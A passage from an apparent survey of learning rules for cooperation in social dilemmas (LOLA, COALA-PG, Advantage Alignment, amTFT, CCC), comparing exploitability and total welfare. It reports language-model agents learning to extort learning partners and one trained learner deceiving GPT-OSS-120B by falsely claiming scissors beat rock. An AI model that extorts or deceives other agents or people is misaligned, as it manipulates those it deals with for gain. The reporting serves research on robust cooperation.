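A partner that learns during the interaction has no fixed best reply, because its behaviour depends on its experience, including its experience with the agent. In 2017, Jakob Foerster and colleagues built this idea into a learning rule called Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA).

Suppose the agent cooperates with probability *p* after its partner cooperates and with probability *q* after its partner defects. In the haulage game, a partner that cooperates gives up 1 point now. In the next round it gains 3 points for each unit by which its cooperation raised the agent's chance of cooperating, so its net gain is:

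3δ(p − q) − 1

If this is positive, the partner learns to cooperate more, and if it is negative, the partner learns to defect more. At δ = 0.9, *p* must exceed *q* by at least 0.37. An ordinary learner ignores this and asks only which *p* and *q* earn most against the partner as it is now. A LOLA agent first works out how the partner's next learning step will change its policy, and then adjusts *p* and *q* to do well against the changed partner:

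maximise J(agent's policy, partner's policy + partner's next learning step)

Here J is the agent's expected total reward. The partner's learning step depends on the agent's policy, so the agent gets credit for making cooperation rewarding for the partner. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that two LOLA agents learning the repeated prisoner's dilemma together arrived at tit-for-tat, which surprised researchers who had seen independent learners defect continuously.

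A LOLA agent has to know its partner's learning rule and policy parameters, which a rival firm would be very unlikely to share. It also has to calculate how a change in its own policy changes the partner's learning step. These second-order calculations are noisy and require too much computation for large networks.

#### Extortion, and how it can end in cooperation

Influencing a learner can produce an unfair result. In the example above, an agent with *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0 gives the partner a clear reason to cooperate, since 3 × 0.9 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.35. Once the partner always cooperates, the agent cooperates only half the time. The agent then earns 3.5 per round and the partner earns 1.5, still more than the 1 it would get by always defecting. Game theorists call this extortion. The agent's owner would prefer it to mutual cooperation, which yields 3, as long as the partner gives in.

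Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, studied when agents that take their partner's learning into account extort and when they cooperate. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, such an agent learned to extort an ordinary learner, even if it started out always defecting. When two extortionists then learned against each other, they moved towards full cooperation. An extortionist makes cooperating more rewarding for its partner, so each gave the other a reason to become more cooperative.

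A group made up only of learning-aware agents stayed stuck in mutual defection during training, but adding ordinary learners led to cooperation. The learning-aware agents learned from the ordinary learners that their behaviour could change a partner's, and they discouraged one another from extortion. LOLA combines these two influences by simulating ordinary learning steps for its partner, starting from the partner's actual policy, which is that of another LOLA agent. LOLA agents cooperated when they simulated a few steps, but with many steps the simulated partner became an ordinary learner that was easy to extort. Two LOLA agents then each tried to extort the other, and both earned little.

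#### A learning rule that needs less information

Meulemans and colleagues also proposed COALA-PG, which does not need the partner's parameters. The agent treats a series of games against a learning partner as one long game. It remembers earlier games, so it can see how the partner's behaviour changes, and it learns by ordinary policy gradient to maximise its reward over the whole series.

Giving each move the right credit is difficult. Ordinary learners usually update after a batch of games played in parallel, so a move in one game affects the partner's behaviour in all the games after the update. COALA-PG therefore credits a move with the agent's later rewards averaged across the batch. It also divides the reward from the current game by the number of games in the batch, because otherwise the immediate gain from defecting would outweigh the move's small effect on the partner's learning.

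Agents trained this way on actual play reproduced the theoretical results. They extorted ordinary learners and cooperated with each other, without being told which kind of partner they faced. M-FOS, an earlier learning-aware rule, ended in defection in the same set-up. In CleanUp-Lite, the COALA-PG agents shared the cleaning more evenly when they played each other, and left more of it to ordinary learners. The ordinary learners were still better off than when they faced agents trained by the rival methods.

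### Language models in social dilemmas

Language models lose their initial cooperativeness under ordinary reinforcement learning and learn mutual defection, as small networks do, even though they start with human text and often with training that encourages helpful behaviour. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two copies of Gemma 2, a small open model with 2 billion parameters, each to maximise its own payoff in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Both ended up defecting and earning 1 per round.

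A method called ShapeLLM then let one of the two agents, the shaper, account for the other's learning. The shaper played a series of five 20-round games and could see a running count of past outcomes. It updated only after the whole series, while its partner updated after each game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper earned 3.96 per round and its partner 0.10, far less than the partner would have earned by always defecting. The shaper had first cooperated enough to keep its partner cooperating, and then gradually cooperated less.

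In the stag hunt, the same method helped both players. Without a shaper, 90% of runs settled on the safe but poorer choice, and both agents averaged 1.30. With a shaper, both earned about 3.96. Garcia Segura and colleagues also tried giving the shaper the sum of both players' payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, while its partner still received only its own. The shaper ended up cooperating with a partner that defected, even though it accounted for the partner's learning.

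#### Advantage Alignment

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, looked for a training method that would produce reciprocity instead of exploitation. They adapted Advantage Alignment, a simpler descendant of LOLA. The advantage A of a move is how much better it turns out than the player's average. Ordinary training makes a move more likely if the agent's own advantage is positive. Advantage Alignment adds a term for the partner:

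training signal = A_own(now) + β · δ · A_partner(now) · [δ · A_own(one round ago) + δ² · A_own(two rounds ago) + …]

The bracket is positive if the agent has recently done better than usual, which in a dilemma mostly means its partner has treated it well. Training then favours moves that help the partner. If the agent has recently done worse than usual, the bracket is negative and training favours moves that hurt the partner. The weight β sets the strength of this effect.

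Suppose two agents start by cooperating half the time in the haulage game, with δ = 0.9 and β = 1. Cooperating has an average advantage of −0.5 for the agent and +1.5 for its partner. If the partner cooperated last round, the agent's advantage in that round averaged +1.5. Counting only that past round, the signal for cooperating now is −0.5 + 0.9 × 1.5 × 0.9 × 1.5 = +1.3. If the partner defected, the signal is −0.5 − 1.8 = −2.3. The agent therefore learns to cooperate after its partner cooperates and defect after its partner defects.

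Piche and colleagues compared this with ordinary training on individual reward and on summed reward. They tested a repeated prisoner's dilemma with neutral labels for the moves, a game of dividing items with publicly known values, and Trust-and-Split, in which two players divide ten coins each round. A private rock-paper-scissors hand determines which player values each coin at 10 and which at 1. The players exchange messages, and then each proposes how many coins to take. They do best on average if they are honest and give all the coins to whoever values them more.

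With individual reward, models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families learned to play greedily in every game. In Trust-and-Split, they reported their hands honestly but then asked for all the coins. The table shows average rewards per round in that game for 7-billion-parameter Qwen models.

| Agent trained with | With a copy of itself | Against a greedy agent | Greedy agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
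| Individual reward | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed reward | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained on summed reward came close to the maximum of 50 when playing copies of themselves, but earned only about a third as much as a greedy partner did. Advantage Alignment gave up part of the joint reward and in return lost little to the greedy agent. It did not reciprocate perfectly, since it earned 44.9 when playing a partner trained on summed reward, which earned 37.1.

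Piche and colleagues then froze the agent and trained a selfish learner against it, which found that it got the highest reward by cooperating. But a learner trained against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which was set to use little reasoning effort, learned to exploit it. The learner sometimes told the larger model that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted a worse split.

The method is not yet dependable. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs with the same settings on Olmo 3, a model from another family, broke down. Removing the partner's term from the signal made every run greedy. Prompting an untrained model to play something like tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the other two games. Training requires the partner's advantages, and therefore its rewards. The finished agent doesn't need either, so a firm could train it against copies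 of itself and deploy it against strangers.

### What each method must know about the partner

Methods that don't use the partner's rewards rely on other conditions instead. The imitator and reciprocal Q-augmentation rely on the partner's situation resembling the agent's own. COALA-PG and ShapeLLM rely on the agent watching a partner learn over many games, which a firm cannot do if it meets each rival once.

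| Method | Partner's rewards | Partner's actions | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team reward | In training | Not needed | A partner trained on the same signal, to avoid exploitation |
| amTFT | In training and in play | In play | A simulator during play, if it estimates debits by rollouts |
| CCC | In training | Not needed | A simulator in training, and steady long-run rewards |
| Q-learning that reaches Pavlov | Not needed | Last round's move | A partner that shares the Q-table, for the proof to apply |
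| Imitator | Not needed | While learning | The partner's states, and a symmetric game |
| Reciprocal Q-augmentation | Not needed | While learning and in play | The same actions and rules for both players |
| LOLA | In training | In training | The partner's policy parameters and learning rule |
| COALA-PG | Not needed | As far as the game shows them | Many games with learning partners, and a mixed training group |
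| ShapeLLM | Not needed | In training and in play | A partner that keeps learning between games |
| Advantage Alignment | In training | As far as the game shows them | Joint training with the partner, or with copies of the agent |

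## Which approach withstands selfish partners?

Two agents that cooperate with copies of themselves can fare very differently against a selfish partner. Researchers first tested this with partners that always defect, then with partners that learn during the interaction, and recently with partners trained to exploit one particular agent. Agents trained on team reward lose heavily in most of these tests. Conditional cooperators lose much less, though how much depends on how quickly they recognise a defection.

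### SelfMatch, Safety and IncentC

Lerer and Peysakhovich scored strategies on three measures, which Peysakhovich and Lerer reused for CCC. S(X, Y) is the average payoff to a player using strategy X when its partner uses Y. C is the cooperative policy and D is the defecting policy.

- SelfMatch(X) = S(X, X), which is what the strategy earns with a copy of itself.
- Safety(X) = S(X, D) − S(D, D), which compares facing a defector with X to facing it by defecting. A large negative number means that defectors exploit X.
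- IncentC(X) = S(C, X) − S(D, X), which is how much more a partner earns by cooperating with X than by defecting against it.

In a 100-round haulage game, the scores per round are:

| Strategy | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Always defect | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | −0.01 | 1.97 |

Tit-for-tat loses one point to a defector in the first round and nothing afterwards, so its Safety is close to zero. A partner earns 3 points per round by cooperating with it and 1.03 by always defecting. The measures cover only partners that always cooperate or always defect, so a partner that cheats occasionally does not affect the score.

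### The Coins tournament

In Coins, Lerer and Peysakhovich trained 100 replicates with each kind of reward and added amTFT to the pairings of π^C and π^D. The table gives the average payoff to the row strategy.

| Strategy | Partner plays π^C | Partner plays π^D | Partner plays amTFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| π^C (team reward) | 68 | −56 | 65 |
| π^D (individual reward) | 109 | 2 | 32 |
| amTFT | 69 | −14 | 63 |

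The team-reward agent has a Safety of −58, because it loses 56 to a defector while a defector in its place would earn 2. Its IncentC is −41, because its partner earns 109 by defecting and 68 by cooperating. amTFT has a Safety of −16 and an IncentC of 33. It avoids nearly three-quarters of the team-reward agent's loss, and its partner earns about twice as much by cooperating as by defecting. Two amTFT agents earn 63 each, compared with 68 each for two team-reward agents, which is a small loss for this protection.

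The tournament included a fourth strategy, Grim, adapted from a 2008 algorithm for repeated games. It defects for the rest of the game as soon as its partner takes any action that π^C would not have taken, so even harmless differences make it defect. Two Grim agents earned 2 each, the same as two defectors, and a steady cooperator paired with Grim lost 56.

### What amTFT loses while testing its partner

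amTFT loses 14 points to a defector because it forgives. Each return to cooperation lets a permanent defector exploit it again, and in an endless game this would happen an unlimited number of times.

If an amTFT agent in the haulage game has a threshold of 2 and punishes for two rounds, a permanent defector exploits it for three rounds, then both defect for two, and the cycle repeats. The defector earns 14 points every five rounds, or 2.8 per round, and the agent earns 0.4 per round. The defector would still do better by cooperating, but the agent would also do better by defecting from the start, earning 1 per round. With ten-round punishments, the defector would average 1.7 and the agent 0.77.

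Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest making each punishment harsher than the one before. If punishments started at two rounds and doubled in length each time, ten of them would cover 2,046 rounds, and the defector would have exploited the agent in only 30 rounds. The drawback is that two cooperative agents that occasionally misjudged each other would also spend longer and longer in mutual defection.

### Pong and Risky Pong

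Lerer and Peysakhovich ran the same tournament in their version of Pong, where a player who concedes a point loses 2. Their results for amTFT are inconsistent. The summary lists a Safety of −1 and an IncentC of 2.5, but the payoffs in the full table give −4 and 0. Peysakhovich and Lerer later reran the tournament with the same 18 pairs of trained agents and added CCC. In the rerun, amTFT scored −5.2 and 2.6, so it loses something to defectors in Pong but still gives its partner a reason to cooperate.

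They also tried Risky Pong, in which a player who concedes a point usually loses nothing but has a 10% chance of losing 20. The expected loss is still 2, so they reused the policies trained in the ordinary game. Each game lasted 1,000 steps.

| Strategy | Pong: SelfMatch | Pong: Safety | Pong: IncentC | Risky Pong: SelfMatch | Risky Pong: Safety | Risky Pong: IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
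| π^C | 0 | −18.4 | −12.3 | −0.7 | −23.6 | −12.8 |
| π^D | −5.9 | 0 | −18.4 | −5.8 | 0 | −22.6 |
| CCC | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| amTFT | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

In ordinary Pong, CCC does slightly better than amTFT on every measure and needs far less computation. In Risky Pong, CCC's Safety falls to −12.2, about half the loss of an unconditional cooperator, and its IncentC becomes negative, so a partner earns more by defecting against it than by cooperating.

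CCC fails here because rare, large losses delay its detection of defectors. The payoffs in ordinary Pong imply that a defector scores about 12 times per game against a steady cooperator. In Risky Pong, there is a 28% chance that none of those 12 points causes a loss, so the agent never sees a sign that its partner is defecting. If a loss does occur, the agent loses 20 points at once and can win them back only one at a time in the rest of the game.

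Scoring still earns the scorer exactly 1 point, so amTFT's Safety and IncentC barely fall. However, the random losses make its simulations noisier, and its payoff when paired with a copy of itself dropped from −1.6 to −3.6. False alarms are a likely cause of the drop.

Coins has no such delay, because a player always loses 2 points when their coin is stolen. When Peysakhovich and Lerer tested CCC in Coins on a larger board, with ten copies of each strategy, it avoided exploitation and maintained cooperation as well as amTFT did. A firm that can see its rival's actions therefore has most reason to prefer amTFT when defections do rare but serious damage.

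### Language models with greedy partners

The three measures also apply to the language models that Piche and colleagues trained. In Trust-and-Split, agents trained on summed reward have a Safety of −10.0, compared with −1.3 for those trained with Advantage Alignment. A partner of the summed-reward agent earns only 0.7 more by being greedy than by cooperating, so the agent loses a lot while its partner gains little. A partner of the Advantage Alignment agent earns 7.1 more by cooperating than by being greedy.

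The results are similar in the game where players divide items whose values they both know. Two greedy agents earn 82.5 each. An agent programmed always to cooperate earns 68.3 against a greedy one, which earns 141.7. The Advantage Alignment agent earns 82.0 against the same greedy partner, which earns only 86.5. However, it does not fully reciprocate cooperation, since it earns 134 against the unconditional cooperator, which earns 102.7.

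### Partners that learn

A tournament defector never changes its behaviour, but a selfish partner in a long relationship may learn which behaviour earns it the most reward. To test whether a learner would discover that cooperating with amTFT was in its interest, Lerer and Peysakhovich fixed one Coins player as a "teacher" and trained the other from scratch on its own reward.

Learners paired with a pure cooperator learned to take its coins. Learners paired with a defector also learned to take every coin, but much more slowly, because the trained defector reached most coins first. Learners paired with amTFT learned to cooperate, and both players got higher payoffs. Even a selfish owner would have done better with amTFT than with a defector.

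The researchers could not repeat this in Pong. Later competitive play deters a learner from scoring now only if the learner gives enough weight to rewards far in the future, and their training algorithm was unstable under that condition. The result for amTFT therefore comes from a single game in which punishment is quick and easy to notice.

### Reciprocal Q-augmentation with a selfish learner

Morri and colleagues tested their method in 2026 with a partner trained only on its own reward, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They chose PPO because PPO agents had earned the lowest total payoffs when playing copies of themselves, so they seemed the hardest partners to persuade to cooperate.

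They used three repeated matrix games. The prisoner's dilemma had the haulage payoffs. In the stag hunt, two hunters earned 4 each, two foragers earned 2 each, and a lone hunter lost 1 while its partner earned 3. In the traveller's dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10. If the numbers match, both players earn that number. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number earns that number plus 2, and the other earns it minus 2. The players earn the most in total if both name 10, but a player who names 9 against a 10 earns 11, so each has a reason to undercut the other, all the way down to 2.

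First, the researchers gave their agent only its cooperative policy, with no way to punish:

| Game | Cooperative agent's payoff | PPO learner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.7 | 3.7 |
| Stag hunt | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 4.9 | 8.5 |

The prisoner's dilemma payoffs match what an unconditional cooperator would earn with a partner that defects in about three-quarters of the rounds. Losses were smaller in the stag hunt, where a selfish partner gains nothing by leaving the hunt. The payoffs there fit a partner that hunted about four-fifths of the time.

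The researchers then restored the agent's switching rule. In one version, they trained both policies in advance and froze them, so only the PPO learner kept learning. In the other, the agent learned its policies while playing the PPO learner. The next table gives the sum of the two players' payoffs.

| Game | Best possible total | Two PPO learners | Switching agent, frozen | Switching agent, still learning |
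|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| Stag hunt | 8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 20 | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

With a total of 5.99 per round, one player can have exploited the other by defecting alone in no more than about one round in 200, because each lone defection cuts that round's total from 6 to 4. The version that was still learning did just as well in the prisoner's dilemma, and it is closer to what a firm would face with an unfamiliar rival.

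The traveller's dilemma was harder. The players' total is always twice the lower number, which averaged about 9.7 with the frozen agent, 8.4 with the learning agent and 7 with two PPO learners. The improvement with the learning agent is uncertain because the total varied by about 3 points between runs.

Switching also helped less in CleanUp-Lite, where coordination matters more than avoiding exploitation. The total payoff averaged 14 for two PPO learners, 16 when a PPO learner played with the switching agent and 18 when it played with the purely cooperative agent. These averages come from five runs and their ranges overlap. When paired with a PPO learner, the switching agent fired its freezing beam about twice as often as the cooperative agent. The PPO learner cleaned somewhat more in response but picked fewer apples.

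### Partners trained to exploit one agent

In a harder test, researchers train the partner against the finished agent and measure how much reward the partner can take, which may reveal weaknesses that a fixed defector would miss. In *Best Response Shaping*, Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of test on POLA, a successor to LOLA that learns reciprocity in Coins. Their exploiter used tree search. Before each move, it simulated many continuations of the game with the agent's actual policy and chose the move that gave it the highest reward.

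The exploiter earned more by sometimes defecting on POLA agents than by always cooperating. POLA had looked safer in tests with a simple defector. In the figures below, an unconditional cooperator would earn −0.31 against the defector, and two unconditional cooperators would earn 0.34 each.

| Agent | Against a constant defector | With a copy of itself | Tree-search partner's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
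| POLA | −0.03 | 0.23 | Defects some of the time |
| Best Response Shaping | −0.11 | 0.33 | Always cooperates |

POLA retaliates more strongly against a constant defector, so it would score higher on Safety, but it is the easier of the two to exploit. A high Safety score is therefore weak evidence that an agent can withstand a partner that adapts its defections to the agent's responses.

LOLA and POLA prepare an agent for a partner that takes a few learning steps. Aghajohari and colleagues instead trained their agent against a "detective", a network that learns to play the best reply to many different agents. The detective runs short simulations to see how the agent would react to each possible move. The agent then learns how to change its own behaviour so that the detective treats it better. Training against the detective alone produced agents that extorted their partners and did not cooperate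 with copies of themselves, so the researchers added self-play. They note that in symmetric games, self-play is equivalent to sharing rewards. Shared reward therefore helps to build the reciprocal agent, as it does for amTFT.

An agent that adapts well during a game can still be exploited. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) describes agents that played against many simple strategies and learned to work out a partner's behaviour and respond to it within a game. When the researchers froze one of these agents and trained another against it, the second learned to extort the first. This was possible because the frozen agent predictably played its best reply.

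Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, included exploiters among the training partners of their agent, DUOS. A neural network determines how DUOS changes its policy after each 20-round match, using only the agent's own experience. The researchers trained an exploiter to do as well as possible against the current version of DUOS, added it to the training partners, and continued training. They did this six times. Each exploiter could see the agent's current policy before choosing its own.

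The effect was clearest in matching pennies, a game of pure conflict in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. There, a measure of how much an opponent could take from the agent fell from 0.376 to 0.144. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent's average tournament score rose only from 2.16 to 2.18 per round. The method picks exploiters by how much they hurt the agent. In matching pennies, the agent's loss equals the exploiter's gain, but in a social dilemma the most harmful partner may not be the most selfish one.

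The DUOS tournament also tested a naive learner, which trains only on its own reward. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it earned 0.90 per round against DUOS, less than the 1 it could have guaranteed by always defecting, while DUOS earned 3.96. By the end, the learner was cooperating in 93% of rounds and DUOS in 16%. Training on individual reward alone therefore does not protect an owner if the partner can influence how the owner's agent learns.

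Training against exploiters has also reduced the advantage of free-riding in groups. *Learning to Contest* (2026) tested cooperative policies in groups of six by training a free-rider to get as much as it could from them. On a scale where 1 means no advantage, the free-rider scored between 1.8 and 2.2 against policies trained with a fixed adversary, and between 1.2 and 1.5 against policies trained with an adversary that kept learning. Three ways of training with a learning adversary worked about equally well.

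### Finding the gaps in a switching rule

None of these exploiters targeted amTFT, CCC or reciprocal Q-augmentation. Lerer and Peysakhovich did describe their teacher experiment as a way to check whether a learner could find a way to cheat, but the networks in their Coins experiments saw only the current board. Such a learner can't remember how many coins it has taken, so it can't steal up to the threshold and then stop.

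A partner with memory could look for the slack that amTFT's threshold and CCC's leniency leave.

Reciprocal Q-augmentation can also leave room for a partner to defect occasionally, because it compares the partner's behavior with the agent's own cooperative policy. If that policy still defects 10% of the time, a cooperating agent's expected payoff from its partner's move in the current round is 2.7 points instead of 3. Each time the partner cooperates, the agent receives 0.3 more than expected, and the score falls by 0.3 unless it is already zero. Each defection raises the score by 2.7. A partner that defected once every ten rounds would never push the score above 2.7, and it would earn 3.1 points per round instead of 3. The PPO learner did not do this, but it had no information about the agent's score.

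An exploiter may gain more from errors in the agent's estimates than from its thresholds. A partner could search for moves whose benefit the agent underestimates and repeat them without building up a debit. To test this, researchers would need to train a learner with memory over long games, let it see the agent's running score, and measure how much more it earned than a steady cooperator. A firm would want that result before relying on a published rule, because a rival could build an exploiter against the rule's defection test.

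## Which approach produces more total welfare?

Total welfare is the sum of all players' payoffs. Agents trained on team reward aim for that sum directly, so the joint payoff of two such agents is the benchmark for a pair of conditional cooperators. Conditional cooperators can fall short of it by punishing a cooperative partner by mistake, losing rounds to a real defector, or failing to coordinate because each has learned a different way to cooperate.

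In the haulage game, an agent that punishes a cooperator by mistake cuts the two firms' total from 6 to 4, and the total falls to 2 if both agents end up punishing. Punishing a real defector also cuts the total, from 4 to 2. The agent's own firm then earns 1 instead of 0, but the two firms together lose unless the defector starts to cooperate.

### One owner for every agent

If one owner runs both agents, no conditional strategy can beat the cooperative policy π^C, which by definition has the highest joint payoff. Two reciprocators can match it only if they never punish, and punishment has no benefit here because there is no defector to deter. π^C is the true optimum, however, and training on team reward does not always find it.

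In Lerer and Peysakhovich's Coins results, mutual cooperation earned each player 66 points more than mutual defection. Two amTFT agents each earned 61 points more than mutual defectors, or 92% of that gain. The table gives the same calculation, with payoffs per player, for the other games in which researchers paired each strategy with a copy of itself.

| Game and strategy | Two selfish agents | Two team-reward agents | Two conditional cooperators | Share of the gain kept |
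|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, CCC | −5.9 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Coins, amTFT | 2 | 68 | 63 | 92% |
| Fishery, CCC | 64 | 141 | 125 | 79% |
| Pong, amTFT | −5.9 | 0 | −1.6 | 73% |
| Trust-and-Split, Advantage Alignment | 27.5 | 49.9 | 41.6 | 63% |
| Risky Pong, amTFT | −5.8 | −0.7 | −3.6 | 43% |

CCC also kept the whole gain in Risky Pong, but defectors exploited it there. A strategy can avoid mistaken punishments just by being slow to punish. An owner who faces no threat from outsiders would do better without punishment.

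### Meeting a real defector

Adding up both players' payoffs in the Coins tournament gives a total for each pairing:

| Pair | Joint payoff |
|---|---|
| π^C and π^C | 136 |
| amTFT and π^C | 134 |
| amTFT and amTFT | 126 |
| π^C and π^D | 53 |
| amTFT and π^D | 18 |
| π^D and π^D | 4 |

A pair loses only 2 points when an amTFT agent plays with a steady cooperator, but 10 points when two amTFT agents play together, probably because one mistaken punishment can set off another.

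Against a fixed defector, an unconditional cooperator produces a larger total than amTFT, 53 points to 18. Each theft lowers the total by one point. With the cooperator, only the defector steals, but when amTFT retaliates, both players do. amTFT is still better for the agent's owner, because the agent loses 14 points instead of 56.

Punishment raises total welfare only if enough partners respond to it. Suppose that every selfish partner exploits an unconditional cooperator, and that a share *x* of them cooperates with amTFT as fully as π^C does while the rest keep defecting. The average total with amTFT is then 134*x* + 18(1 − *x*), which exceeds the unconditional cooperator's 53 when *x* is above 0.30. Selfish learners learned to cooperate with amTFT in Lerer and Peysakhovich's teacher experiment, so in Coins *x* probably exceeds 0.30 among partners that learn, though it does not among partners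 with fixed policies.

The response also has to be clear enough for a partner to learn from. In Coins, the imitators built by Eccles and colleagues earned more in total than two selfish learners but less than amTFT agents, which respond more sharply. Eccles and colleagues suggest that an imitator might do better by matching the extremes of its partner's recent behaviour instead of a fading average.

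### Reciprocal Q-augmentation against QMIX

Morri and colleagues make the strongest claim against shared reward, reporting that their method outperforms fully cooperative algorithms trained on it. They added reciprocal Q-augmentation to MASAC, a standard multi-agent learning algorithm, and compared it with six existing algorithms, each playing a copy of itself. They tuned every algorithm separately on each game to get the highest total reward. They chose QMIX to represent full cooperation because it learns from the sum of both agents' rewards.

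The first tests used the same three repeated matrix games as the tests with a PPO learner. Pairs of agents with reciprocal Q-augmentation quickly reached the best total welfare in all three games and stayed there in all five runs. QMIX fell short of it in all three games.

Morri and colleagues then changed one player's payoffs in all three games. The prisoner's dilemma became the asymmetric version described earlier. In the stag hunt, the second player earned 4.5 when both hunted, 3.5 when it foraged alone and nothing when both foraged. In the traveller's dilemma, its bonus for naming the lower number fell from 2 to 1, and its penalty for naming the higher one rose from 2 to 3. The highest combined payoffs became 10 in the prisoner's dilemma, 8.5 in the stag hunt and 20 in the traveller's dilemma, and the new method again reached them consistently.

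These results do not show that reciprocity beats shared reward, because the agents were not reciprocating. In self-play they followed only their cooperative policy, with no switch to punishment. That policy maximises what Morri and colleagues describe as a crude approximation of the total reward. The results therefore compare two ways of pursuing the same team goal, one using the real sum of rewards and the other an estimate of it. An estimate is useful when rivals keep their payoffs private, but it has no obvious advantage when one owner can see both payoffs.

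QMIX's failures look more like failures of training. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating adds 2 to the team total whatever the partner does, and QMIX can represent such values exactly. A learner that tries both moves often enough should easily learn to cooperate.

The other two games are harder for QMIX, but they aren't evidence against shared reward either. In the stag hunt, the team earns 8 if both hunt, 2 if only one does and 4 if both forage. QMIX cannot represent these values exactly, but if the partner hunts half the time, hunting earns the team 5 on average and foraging earns 3, so early exploration should favour hunting. In the traveller's dilemma, the team earns twice the lower number. If the partner names every number equally often, naming 10 earns the team 12 on average and naming 9 earns 11.8, so a learner gets very little signal to choose 10 over 9.

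QMIX and MASAC also differ in how they explore and how they learn a policy, so the experiment changed both the algorithm and the reward. Training MASAC on the summed reward would separate the two effects.

### CleanUp-Lite

CleanUp-Lite, the two-player version of Clean Up, is a harder test of the methods. Its grid is only four by five cells, with the orchard in one column and the river in another, and a player can freeze the other for five steps if they are within two cells of each other.

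Morri and colleagues measured three things over five runs:

- **Welfare** is the two players' total reward.
- **Equality** is 1 − |r₁ − r₂| / (r₁ + r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the players' rewards. It is 1 when they earn the same and 0 when one of them earns everything. Rewards of 12 and 6 give 0.67.
- **Efficiency** is the number of apples picked divided by the amount of dirt cleaned.

Agents with reciprocal Q-augmentation had the highest welfare and efficiency, and tied for the highest equality with ISAC, an algorithm in which each agent learns separately. QMIX agents earned a high total reward but divided it very unevenly. Efficiency can mislead without the welfare figure, because a pair of agents that hardly cleaned could score well on efficiency by collecting a few apples early.

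ISAC and plain MASAC also matched QMIX's total. If algorithms without QMIX's shared reward can do as well as QMIX, the choice of algorithm matters at least as much as the choice of reward in this game. The result supports reciprocal Q-augmentation as a good way to learn cooperation from private rewards, but it is weak evidence about the highest total a team reward can achieve.

#### Where punishment did not help

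The table gives fuller results for the CleanUp-Lite tests with a selfish PPO learner. The apple and dirt figures are for the PPO learner alone.

| Pair | Total payoff | Apples picked | Dirt cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two PPO learners | 14 ± 5 | 40 ± 40 | 160 ± 40 |
| PPO with the purely cooperative agent | 18 ± 5 | 100 ± 60 | 160 ± 90 |
| PPO with the switching agent | 16 ± 2 | 80 ± 29 | 189 ± 22 |

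The averages favour pure cooperation, but the paper does not define the ± figures in this table. If they are standard deviations over five runs, the gap between 14 and 18 is about 1.3 standard errors, and the gap between 16 and 18 is about 0.8. Either gap could easily be due to chance. With this much variation, researchers would need about 25 runs per pair to have a good chance of detecting a real difference of 4 points.

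The experiment therefore doesn't show that punishment lowered welfare compared with pure cooperation, and there is no sign that punishment raised it. The results were much clearer in the matrix games. In the prisoner's dilemma, a PPO learner and a purely cooperative agent earned a combined 4.4, and switching to punishment raised the total to 5.99.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the partner can cooperate fully as soon as the punishment ends, but in CleanUp-Lite, punishment freezes the partner. A frozen partner can't clean, so dirt builds up and both players have fewer apples to pick.

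### Idle agents

Team reward has its own coordination failure, in which a lazy agent leaves the work to its partner. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, using a kitchen game based on Overcooked. Two agents share 1 point for picking up an onion and 10 for putting it in a pot, but each individually loses 0.2 points for moving and 2 for colliding. Standard training always ended with one agent avoiding movement while its partner did the work.

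The private costs give each agent a selfish reason to stand still, so this game is not a pure case of team reward. Their second game, Tag, had no such costs. Two chasers shared a point whenever either caught a runner, yet standard training still produced policies that resembled free-riding. The total reward in training did not reveal the problem because the chasers did well with their training partners. Scores dropped sharply when the researchers paired chasers from different training runs.

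Their remedy trains each agent against an adversary that plays much like its partner but departs from the partner's policy in the most damaging way. This makes relying on the partner risky, because the partner might stop working. Free-riding disappeared once the agents were sufficiently averse to this risk. With their original partners, agents trained this way scored higher in the kitchen game and slightly lower in Tag, but they did much better with new partners in both games. The researchers also trained pairs of language models to solve maths problems by debating. When the models were paired with partners of a different size, the share of problems that both answered correctly rose in all six pairings, by 3% to 19%.

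Total welfare is sometimes higher when one agent rests. In one of Qu and colleagues' small examples, both players receive 1 if at least one of them works, and working costs 0.4. If only one works, they earn 0.6 and 1, for a total of 1.6. If both work, they earn 0.6 each, for a total of 1.2. A single owner of both would therefore want one to rest. The same logic applies to the full-time cleaner in Willis and colleagues' Clean Up runs. Before the agents shared rewards, three of them cleaned at the start, left to pick apples, and came back only when the apples stopped growing.

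Other groups clearly do lose output. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) trained seven agents on team reward in Clean Up. Only two learned to harvest, while the others cleaned or did nothing, and the group ate about 40 apples per game. The researchers then replaced the sum of the agents' expected rewards with the sum of their logarithms, so that taking one agent from 1 apple to 2 counts as much as taking another from 10 to 20. All seven agents then harvested similar amounts, and the group ate about 120 apples per game.

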